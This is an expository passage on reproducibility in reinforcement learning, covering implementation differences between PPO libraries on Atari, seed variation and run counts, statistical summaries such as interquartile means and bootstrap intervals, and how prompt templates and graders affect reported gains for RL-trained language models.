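Most of the standard errors are between 350 and 625, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Even so, the choice of code matters more here than the choice of network, and it affects which network looks best. The three-layer network ties for first in Baselines and comes last in rllab++.

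Henderson and colleagues' comparison of TRPO codebases is harder to trust. A supplementary table lists HalfCheetah scores of 3,576 for rllab and 1,046 for Baselines, supposedly with the same settings. But the rllab score comes from Islam and colleagues, who trained for about 12,500 episodes, or 12.5 million steps if each episode lasted the usual 1,000. The Baselines score matches one that Henderson and colleagues list elsewhere for 2 million steps. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in training length.

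The two papers also report different best batch sizes for TRPO, meaning the number of steps the agent collects before each update. Islam and colleagues found that the largest batch, 25,000 steps, worked best. Henderson and colleagues found that 1,024 steps worked best and that larger batches did progressively worse. Both findings can be correct, and they probably differ because Islam and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so their largest batch also meant 25 times as much data as the smallest. Henderson and colleagues measured training in steps, so a larger batch meant fewer updates.

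Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to publish all their settings and code, and to check that a baseline matches its original scores before comparing anything with it. These two papers provided good evidence that implementations of the same algorithm could differ greatly, but neither traced a gap between codebases to particular lines of code.

### The details inside PPO

TRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are close relatives, which makes them a good test of how much the unpublished details matter. Both try to increase the average of

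$$\rho A, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\rho$ compares the probability of an action under the new and old policies, and $A$, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. TRPO enforces a limit on the average distance between the two policies. PPO instead stops giving credit once $\rho$ moves too far from 1 in the direction that would raise the score. With a clip range of 0.1, an action that worked well and had a probability of 0.20 earns no further credit once its probability reaches 0.22.

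PPO usually scored higher. Besides clipping, which was the obvious explanation, the PPO code in Baselines had features that have little to do with the published idea. For example, it lowered the learning rate during training, started the network from specially chosen weights, capped the size of each gradient and limited how far a value estimate could move in one update.

Separating the effect of an algorithm from the effect of extra features in its code requires four agents: each of the two algorithms with the features and without them. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that such "code-level optimizations" account for most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO and fundamentally change how the methods function. The PPO program was better than the TRPO program, but this was weak evidence for PPO's clipped objective because most of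 the advantage came from features that either algorithm could use.

The effect of these details can also depend on the environment's settings, so a feature that is harmless with one reward wrapper can severely impair an agent with another. The usual Atari settings for PPO limit the change in a value estimate to 0.1 per round of updates. If a wrapper clips rewards to between −1 and 1, an estimate might need to rise by 5, which takes about 50 rounds. With unclipped rewards, it might need to rise by 5,000, which takes about 50,000 rounds.

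The Baselines code changed over time. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) collects published PPO scores from several libraries. In Breakout, the original paper's code scored 275, an early version of its successor in Baselines scored 114, and the last version scored 409. These scores come from separate benchmark runs, so the code may not be the only difference. According to the post, the developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL wrote their versions to closely match the last Baselines version, and both also score about 400.

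### Five implementations on 56 games

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They had found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent, and they tested whether that assumption was justified. They used differential testing, which means giving several programs the same input and looking for differences in the output. Because training is random, they compared groups of runs instead of single outputs.

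Hundal and colleagues began with a pilot study of five DQN implementations on three Atari games. Most did worse than Dopamine's, which DQN's creators had vouched for. In the source code, they found two differences between Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3. The first is how they fill the gap at the start of an episode, when four frames are not yet available. Stable-Baselines3 uses copies of a frame, and Dopamine uses zeros. The second is when they start to lower the rate of random actions during training. Stable-Baselines3 does so immediately, while Dopamine keeps the rate constant for a while. Hundal and colleagues suggest that the second difference explains why the agents learned at different speeds, but they did not test it separately.

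The main experiment tested the PPO implementations from Baselines, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou on 56 games. Each implementation played each game in five runs of 40 million frames, for a total of 1,400 runs. The study took about 10,000 GPU hours, including follow-up tests. The implementations used the settings from the original PPO paper, without a memory layer. Each run's result was its average score over the last 100 training episodes, converted to the usual scale from random play to the performance of a professional human tester.

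On Atari games, the PPO implementations in Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human score in 50% of their runs, while those in RLlib and Tianshou did so in under 15%. A researcher who used only RLlib or Tianshou might have concluded that PPO performs poorly on these games.

### Why two implementations seemed to fail

The scores suggest that Tianshou's result is mostly a measurement error. These are average returns for seven of the games.

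| Game | Baselines | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Tianshou | RLlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.8 | −19.9 |
| Freeway | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 12.8 |
| Enduro | 998.6 | 881.9 | 1,018.5 | 939.6 | 0.0 |
| Breakout | 407.2 | 418.4 | 410.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Battle Zone | 20,734 | 23,426 | 19,256 | 3.9 | 3,486 |
| Atlantis | 2,088,141 | 881,192 | 946,388 | 632 | 29,882 |
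| Skiing | −23,134 | −30,000 | −30,000 | −2,912 | −16,443 |

Tianshou matches the three successful implementations in Pong, Freeway and Enduro. In Battle Zone it averages 3.9 points, although the game awards points in thousands. Even the RLlib agent, which learned little in most games, averages 3,486 there. In Skiing, where the rewards are penalties, Tianshou looks by far the best.

This is the pattern to expect if Tianshou's figures are sums of clipped rewards and the others are real game points. The training script supports this explanation. *Unable to replicate original PPO performance* (rajfly, 2024), a bug report from the study, includes a script adapted from Tianshou's own Atari example. The script applies wrappers that clip rewards and end an episode at each lost life, then logs the resulting returns. The logged "score" is therefore roughly the number of times the agent scored during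 one life. In Pong and Freeway, it equals the real score because every reward is already −1, 0 or 1 and there are no lives to lose.

A contributor to Tianshou asked in the thread whether the reward outputs were consistent across libraries, and rajfly replied that the rewards were clipped for all of them. The agents may well have trained on clipped rewards, but CleanRL's 946,388 points in Atlantis cannot be a sum of clipped rewards, since an episode there has at most 27,000 steps. Hundal and colleagues report that Tianshou's developers later traced the low scores to a misleading code example, which is consistent with Tianshou's scores being clipped and CleanRL's not. The "under 15%" figure is therefore very weak evidence of how well Tianshou's PPO plays.

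RLlib's failure was real, because its agent lost nearly every point in Pong, where clipping changes nothing. But the cause may be the script rather than the library. *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, a post on the forum of RLlib's parent project, Ray, includes the code and has no recorded answer. The script's "reshape" command may be the problem. The network expects the four stacked frames as four separate pictures, but the command that is meant to produce this layout regroups the numbers without reordering them. Baselines-style wrappers store the four values for each pixel next to each other. If RLlib's wrapper does the same, each "picture" that reached the network was a quarter of the screen with all four frames interleaved. Nobody seems to have tested this. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration mistake could have affected RLlib's result.

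Tianshou's developers have since added tests that check whether training gives identical results across development branches, according to Tianshou's *Releases* page. Such tests catch accidental changes within one library but would not reveal that two libraries count points differently.

### The time limit in Baselines

The three successful implementations performed similarly when Hundal and colleagues pooled all the games. When they tested each game separately, the averages differed significantly in nine of the 56 games. They then looked for possible causes in the source code.

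One cause was the limit on episode length. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL used Gymnasium, which limits Atari episodes to 108,000 frames. Baselines used the older Gym, whose default limit was higher. rajdeepsh's *Atari environments do not default to 108K frames (27K steps) per episode* gives a one-line correction that limits episodes to 27,000 steps of four frames each. Hundal and colleagues applied it and retrained the Baselines agents. The last column of the table shows the p-value after this change, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the three implementations were equal.

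| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, limit matched | p, limit matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 0.09 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | 0.11 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.996 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | 0.000000003 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.006 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.04 |
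| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.01 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.03 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.008 |

In Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis, the significant difference between PPO implementations disappeared. An environment setting that came with the library had caused it, rather than the PPO code itself.

In Atlantis, the Baselines agent probably scored higher because it played for longer, not because it played better. With the matched limit it scored about 7.9 points per frame, if its episodes ran to the end. At that rate, 2,088,141 points would take about 266,000 frames. In Double Dunk and Tennis the longer limit lowered the score, perhaps because a losing agent had more time to lose points. The limit could also have affected what the agents learned, since it determines how often they start a new game. Testing the original Baselines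 agents under the 108,000-frame limit, without retraining them, would separate the effect on learning from the effect of longer play.

Hundal and colleagues found two more differences in the code. Baselines used a different function to limit the size of gradients, and it could average gradients over several processes. The researchers switched off each feature in turn and retrained, but the differences between the implementations remained.

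### The six remaining games

Six of the nine differences have no confirmed explanation. In reply to the bug reports, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL developers suggested the handling of time limits and value clipping as possible causes. A commenter in the thread started by hexonfox (2024), *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation*, explained that Baselines mishandles truncation at time limits, and that Stable-Baselines3 corrects the mistake while CleanRL keeps it, but was unsure how much this matters for Atari games.

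If truncation caused the score differences, Stable-Baselines3 should be the outlier among the three. It is in Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon. In Chopper Command, however, the outlier is Baselines, which scores less than a fifth of the others' points, so that game needs a different explanation. Truncation can affect only agents whose episodes last the full 108,000 frames.

Some of the six differences may be due to chance. Hundal and colleagues tested 56 games and counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05, so about three games would be expected to show a significant difference even if all the implementations were identical. Chance would produce a few false positives among many consistent games, so the consistency of the other games does not rule out random seeds as the cause, as hexonfox argued it did. Correcting for 56 tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/56, or about 0.0009.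 With the time limits matched, only the difference in Chopper Command is still significant.

Five runs per game can also be too few to detect real differences. In Kangaroo, Stable-Baselines3 averaged 8,087 points and Baselines 4,368. In Yars' Revenge, CleanRL averaged 43,312 and Stable-Baselines3 22,769. The runs varied so much that neither difference counted as significant. The forty-seven games counted as agreeing are therefore only those in which the study could not detect a difference.

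The agreement between the three implementations is not surprising, since the developers of two of them deliberately copied the details of the third. It shows that careful copying works, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if three groups wrote PPO from the published description alone.

### Rerunning an earlier study with different code

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the implementation could overturn a published conclusion. They repeated three of Islam and colleagues' DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah, using Stable-Baselines3's DDPG with the original study's settings, and ran each configuration five times.

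| Setting | Islam and colleagues | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 400, 300 is best | 400, 300 ties with 100, 100 |
| Reward scale | No rescaling is best | All three scales tie |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Two of the three conclusions changed. Islam and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a guide to choosing settings, and other researchers have cited it more than 300 times. Someone who followed its advice with a different DDPG implementation might have seen no improvement.

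The rerun does not prove that the DDPG code caused both changes. Islam and colleagues used HalfCheetah-v1, while Hundal and colleagues name only "HalfCheetah", and the current Stable-Baselines3 runs on Gymnasium, which no longer includes version 1. The environment and the simulator may therefore have changed along with the algorithm's code. Islam and colleagues also say that their third network had two layers of 64 units, not 100. If that is correct, the rerun found a tie with a network that the original study never tested. Five runs may also have been too few to detect a small difference.

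Henderson and colleagues' comparison of three DDPG codebases independently supports the result on network size. The best network again depended on the code, and all three ran in the same study on the same version of HalfCheetah.

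## Random variation and the number of runs

In games such as Kangaroo, even large gaps between PPO implementations were not significant, because scores varied so much between runs. Such variation affects every comparison of trained agents, and the larger it is, the more runs a comparison needs.

### Why the same settings give different scores

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares trained agents to laboratory rats of one breed, which differ through nature and nurture. Each agent's neural network starts with random weights, so two agents differ before they have seen any data. They then see different data because they explore at random and the environment may also be random. These differences tend to grow, since an agent that happens to find a reward early changes its policy, visits different states and learns from different experience.

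Fixing every seed removes these sources, but the scores can still differ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the random numbers a program uses and doesn't guarantee the same result. An important remaining source is arithmetic on GPUs, the parallel processors on which most neural networks train. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. For example, a computer that kept only three digits and added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would get 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 twice. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 100.8 up to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) mentions two further causes: software that automatically picks the fastest algorithm for an operation, and "atomic"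 operations, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured these sources one at a time. Five runs with every source fixed had identical learning curves. When only the GPU arithmetic could vary, the agents took the same actions for tens of thousands of steps before rounding differences made them choose different ones and the runs diverged. Fixing only the exploration seed helped little in a random environment, because the agents took the same random actions at the same time steps but in different states.

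Researchers can force a GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that this gives identical results only on GPUs of the same type, because different types divide the same calculation differently. Even if a group publishes its code, settings and seeds, researchers with other hardware may therefore be unable to reproduce exactly the same agent.

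### Exact repetition in GzDRL

A robot simulator can add another source of variation. Researchers often connect an agent to Gazebo, a widely used simulator, through messaging software called ROS 2. Message delays vary, so the same action can take effect at a different moment in each run. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, removed the messaging and ran the agent and the simulator in one process. Over 100 trials, the simulated flights were effectively identical with this setup but diverged from one another with ROS 2.

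They then trained PPO to make a simulated drone hover. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, and they tested every saved policy on the same 20 episodes. Five runs with the same seed all finished with a return of 18.43, and their saved policies had identical parameters. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and no two produced the same policy.

The same-seed result is strong evidence that others with the same setup could reproduce a run. It doesn't show how well PPO usually does on this task, because five identical runs give no more information about that than one. If a researcher modified PPO, trained it with the same seed and got 19.0, anyone could reproduce the gain of 0.57. But that gain is less than half the standard deviation between seeds, so another seed might well reverse it.

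The five different seeds give a rough estimate of PPO's average return. If returns are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16.5 to 19.7. This interval may be too narrow. Haridevan and colleagues kept the environment's seed fixed in both groups, so the standard deviation of 1.27 reflects only the randomness in the learning algorithm.

### Ways to summarise many runs

Most benchmarks contain several tasks, so researchers have to combine scores across both runs and tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended four tools for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). The invented scores below show how they work. Two algorithms each play two games, four times per game, and the scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a human player.

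| Algorithm (invented scores) | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 52, 54, 56 | 60, 62, 64, 66 | 58 | 58 |
| B | 0, 58, 60, 62 | 0, 68, 70, 72 | 48.75 | 62 |

The *interquartile mean*, which McLean and colleagues used for Meta-World, is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled here from both games. B's eight scores, in order, are 0, 0, 58, 60, 62, 68, 70 and 72. Dropping two from each end leaves 58, 60, 62 and 68, which average 62. The same calculation for A gives 58, so B leads on the interquartile mean, although A leads on the ordinary mean.

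A *stratified bootstrap interval* estimates how much such a summary might change with other seeds. A program draws four scores at random from the four in each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. "Stratified" means the program draws separately within each game, so every game keeps the same number of runs.

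A *performance profile* plots the proportion of runs that score above each threshold. All of A's runs score above 40, compared with 75% of B's, but only 12.5% of A's runs score above 65, compared with 37.5% of B's. The curves therefore cross, which a single average would not show.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other on the same game, averaged over the games. In each game, three of B's four runs beat all of A's and the fourth beats none, so the probability that B improves on A is 75%. The measure does not depend on the size of a win or loss.

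Whether B is better depends on whether its two failures matter. Patterson and colleagues object to the interquartile mean because it drops the lowest quarter of the scores, which removes such failures. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, where the agent should land a spacecraft, some agents flew off into space, and in Cliff World a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They find the interquartile mean most useful for collections of tasks such as Atari, where a few trivial or nearly impossible games would otherwise dominate the average, and they report that this was its original purpose.

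The bootstrap has a related weakness, because it can only redraw scores the researcher has already seen. On the PuddleWorld task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure (0.95 to the tenth power), and the interval will then be too high and too narrow. In this case, Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for a good estimate of the average.

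### Two re-examinations of published results

Atari 100k allows an agent 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Researchers used to rank algorithms on it by averaging each algorithm's runs on every game and taking the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, for a total of 13,000 runs. They could then draw small groups of runs and check how much a published median might have changed with other seeds. Estimating the medians reliably took about 50 to 100 runs per game, far more than papers normally use.

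Two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow adapted to learn from little data. OTR had the higher published median, but the larger set of runs suggests that DER may be better.

A third algorithm, CURL, had also appeared to improve on DER, but the main problem with that comparison was the evaluation protocol rather than the number of runs. CURL's scores were the best of several evaluations, while DER's measured performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did better than CURL's published results. More runs under the two original protocols would have made CURL's apparent lead look more certain.

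Patterson and colleagues re-examined the comparison of SAC with DDPG on HalfCheetah from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, using 30 runs instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average was lower than published. The average matched once they added a phase of 10,000 random actions that was in the code but not in the paper. The runs still varied more than in the original, and the closest match came from keeping only the best five of the 30.

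This does not show that the original researchers selected their seeds, because both sets of graphs shade the area between the worst and best run, and that area grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap between worst and best is about 2.3 standard deviations for five runs and 4.1 for 30, which is enough to explain the wider band. The experiment does show how much selection would help, since the best five of 30 runs average about one and a half standard deviations above the true mean.

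### How many runs a ranking needs

For two algorithms, a standard formula gives a first estimate. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true difference is $\Delta$, the number of runs per algorithm that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With GzDRL's standard deviation of 1.27, detecting a true difference of 1 point would take 26 runs of each algorithm and detecting half a point would take 102. Halving the difference quadruples the cost. (For the run-to-run variation measured in one language-model project, *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the requirement at about 99 runs per method for a gain of two percentage points.)

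Ranking many algorithms over many tasks is harder. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, simulated the whole process of doing so. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, such as grid worlds and a cart that balances a pole. That gave more than 37 million runs, enough to treat the averages as the true values. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per combination of algorithm and environment, and checked each study's 95% bootstrap intervals against the true values.

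A set of intervals fails if any algorithm's true score lies outside its interval, which should happen in at most 5% of studies. When every environment counted equally, the intervals failed too often in small studies. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on the intervals with fewer than 100 seeds, though a caption in the same paper puts the threshold for equal weights at 50. Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, so many overlapped.

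Equal weights can also favour an algorithm that happens to suit the most common kind of environment. Jordan and colleagues therefore tried "adversarial" weights, chosen by an imaginary opponent so that no algorithm can rank first because of the weights alone. With these weights, the intervals widened to 0.18, and finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless one algorithm dominated in every environment. Algorithms that performed very differently needed far fewer seeds than similar ones, and adding environments reduced the uncertainty.

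The estimate of hundreds to thousands of runs seems sound for a complete ranking of similar algorithms but too high as a general rule. Jordan and colleagues set a demanding standard. They wanted all eight intervals to be right at once, corrected for 112 combinations of algorithm and environment, and counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals did not overlap. A researcher who asks only whether a new method beats one baseline needs fewer runs. However, their bootstrap intervals were narrower than the alternative they tested, and they regard the resulting seed counts as an approximate lower bound for the question they asked.

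*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must also avoid unsafe behaviour, reaches a less strict conclusion from 20 seeds on eight tasks. The average half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods, but on most tasks, using more than five improved precision only slightly. The two findings are compatible because an interval of plus or minus 22% is narrow enough to show that one method scores twice as much as another, but too wide to show a difference of 5%.

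### Getting more from a limited budget

Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few. Their advice is largely about how to ask questions that need fewer runs. Two of them, Adam White and Martha White, also worked on the 2024 simulation.

One way to reduce the number of runs needed is to pair them. The researcher trains both algorithms with the same seeds, subtracts the scores seed by seed and analyses the differences. If a seed gives both agents a difficult starting position, the subtraction removes much of that position's effect. If the scores have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 26 runs in the GzDRL example to 13, and a correlation of zero would leave the number unchanged. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning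 via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this design with 50 shared seeds.

Pairing works best when the agent and the environment have separate random-number generators. If they share one and the two agents have neural networks of different sizes, the larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights. The environment then draws a different starting position for each agent, even though both runs use seed 0. With separate generators, both agents start in the same position.

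It is unclear how much pairing helps with large networks. Patterson and colleagues show its benefit in Mountain Car, a small control task, where the paired differences between two algorithms revealed an early gap that separate learning curves obscured. But Agarwal and colleagues found that even two runs of the same algorithm with the same seed were only weakly correlated on a GPU. Runs of two different algorithms are unlikely to be more strongly correlated, so pairing may save very few runs on Atari. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude from this that a standard list of seeds would not solve the problem.

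Researchers can also save runs by deciding the number during the experiment. The *AdaStop* test (Mathieu and Della Vecchia, 2023) adds runs in groups and stops as soon as the results distinguish the algorithms. It corrects for testing the data repeatedly, because without a correction, a researcher who keeps adding seeds until a difference becomes significant will eventually find one by chance.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier method by Jordan and others that used 1,000 to 10,000 runs. That many runs would take too much computation in deep reinforcement learning, so they prefer to keep the number of runs small, choose summary statistics that vary less and show the remaining uncertainty. This is a sensible way to report a benchmark, but it leaves many comparisons undecided.

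Jordan and colleagues want researchers to rely less on which algorithm scores highest and more on *scientific testing*, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their example, an agent explores four connected rooms, where a goal ten steps away gives a reward of 5 and another 17 steps away gives 10. Some agents received a bonus for trying actions they had rarely taken, and others began each episode in a state they had rarely visited. The researchers asked whether each method improved the agent's behaviour everywhere or only along its usual route, and measured how far its value estimates were from the best achievable values in every state.

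Starting in rarely visited states improved behaviour over more of the map, and worked about as well as starting in a random state. No method came close to the best values, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they never reduced the learning rate. In a related experiment, the agent's behaviour depended on the size of the bonus, which a benchmark with a single bonus size would not have shown. A very large bonus made the agent practically ignore the real goals until the bonus faded, while a very small one left it stuck at the nearer goal.

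Scientific testing still requires repetition, and this example used 100 runs per method, which was practical because the environment was tiny. For environments where a researcher can complete only one run, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing a trained agent, switching its exploration method for a short time, measuring the effect and restoring the agent before trying the next method. Patterson and colleagues argue that a group that can complete only three runs on Atari should do different research, just as a laboratory that can afford only one rat should.

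### How much runs vary

All these calculations depend on the spread of the scores, which researchers usually have to guess from a few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood measured this spread in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) by training PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from Gymnasium and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. PPO ran for 10 million steps and SAC for 1 million. Each run's score was its average return over all training episodes, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the final result.

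Only about 32% of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Some were lopsided and others had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed and most of the others did well. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 17% in five runs and 34% in three. Almost no run scored near the average, and the failed runs scored more than one standard deviation below it.

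Tanaka and Mahmood also warn against reading a confidence interval as a measure of reliability. The interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, while the spread of the runs stays the same. They propose a simple alternative, which is to divide the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles by the possible range of scores. On the DeepMind tasks, they also tested TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment.

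| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 5th percentile | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 95th percentile | 35.1 | 32.6 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Gap, 21 tasks only | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

All figures are percentages of the maximum score. The first three rows of scores are averages over 48 tasks. The last row leaves out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm hardly learned anything, because runs that all fail have a small spread and would make an algorithm look reliable.

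The ranges for PPO and SAC overlap almost completely, so a few runs could put either one first. DQN and Rainbow are much easier to rank. Tanaka and Mahmood trained each of them 100 times on five Atari games, and Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 48.8, well above DQN's 95th percentile of 28.4. The spread was similar for both algorithms, but the difference between them was so large that one run of each would usually have ranked them correctly. A fixed rule such as "use ten seeds" is therefore too strict for some comparisons and too lax for others. A pilot study helps, but ten runs can easily miss a failure that occurs in one run out of 20.

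### When the tasks differ

The spread between runs also depends on the environment's settings. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top of the hill. The original version had no short time limit, but OpenAI's Gym introduced one of 200 steps. An agent that gets stuck loses 200 points under that limit, but could lose 10,000 under a limit of 10,000 steps. Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits produced better averages and much less variation. A group that used the short limit would report a narrower confidence interval from the same number of seeds, and its algorithm would look more dependable than it is on the original task.

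If two groups use different settings, the gap between their scores combines the effect of the algorithms with the effect of the settings. Running more seeds reduces the random error in the measured gap but does not remove the effect of the settings. In the Meta-World reruns, 1,000 seeds instead of ten would have given an almost exact estimate of the gap between MOORE on V2 rewards and Soft Modularization on V1 rewards, but most of that gap would still have come from the difference in rewards.

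## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer, a program grades it, and training makes answers with high grades more likely. Papers report how much the model's score rose. This gain depends heavily on settings that many readers would not consider part of the environment.

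### What the environment consists of

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The episode ends when the model writes a special end token or reaches its token limit. In the paper's experiments, the reward is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

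| Setting | Part of the decision process | Closest equivalent in games and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Distribution of starting states | List of games or starting positions |
| Prompt template, the fixed text around each question | Starting state | Observation wrapper |
| Tools, such as a command line | Actions and transitions | Simulator |
| Token, step or time limit | End of the episode | Time limit |
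| Grader | Reward function | Reward function and its wrappers |

The sampling temperature and top-p control how randomly the model picks tokens. They are part of the policy, and both affect the score.

A response that hits the token limit before stating an answer counts as a failure and receives no reward. The text so far shows how many tokens the model has used, but not how many remain unless the template states the limit.

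Graders involve choices too, even when they are deterministic programs rather than trained models, a distinction made in *What Broke & Why*. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes one choice in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematical models. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the code extracts something else, it looks for a letter in the response. Without this step, a grader might extract "12" from a response that correctly chose option C, whose value is 12, and mark the response wrong.

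### How an unsuitable template creates a gain

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems, but with a particular template it puts only 35 of those answers where the grader can find them, so it scores 35. Training rewards only answers the grader can find, so the model learns to put them in the right place. Its score then rises to 60 even if it learns no mathematics. A short token limit can have the same effect if the untrained model reaches the limit before answering and training teaches it to answer sooner.

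Liu and colleagues measured how much the prompt template affects the scores of two Qwen2.5-Math *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not separately trained to follow instructions. The R1 template describes a conversation and includes an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer inside tags. The Qwen template includes an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The scores are average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

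| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model separately with the R1 template, the Qwen template and the question alone. With a suitable set of training questions, it reached about 40% in every case. Because the scores before training differed, the gain was about 32 points with the R1 template and 7 with the question alone. They conclude that the template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

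In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem, which raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. To measure the effect of format, they trained another copy with a reward for any answer the grader could read, right or wrong. This copy scored only 8.6 points lower than the first, so the format reward alone accounts for 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained. Liu and colleagues got 61.8% from the untrained model just by removing the template, which also suggests that most of the gain required no new mathematical skill. The remaining 8.6 points are still a surprising gain from a single training problem.

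*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives the base and trained models the same prompt to make its comparison fair. The comparison is still uneven, because only the trained model was trained with its template. Such a comparison measures how much training helped with that prompt. To find out whether training achieved more than a better prompt would have, researchers also need the base model's score with a prompt that suits it.

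### Re-scoring published models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on three mathematics benchmarks under different test settings. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, the same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Switching to another evaluation library left one model at 26.6% and lowered another from 22.2% to 17.7%, though with three seeds and 30 problems this drop could be due to chance.

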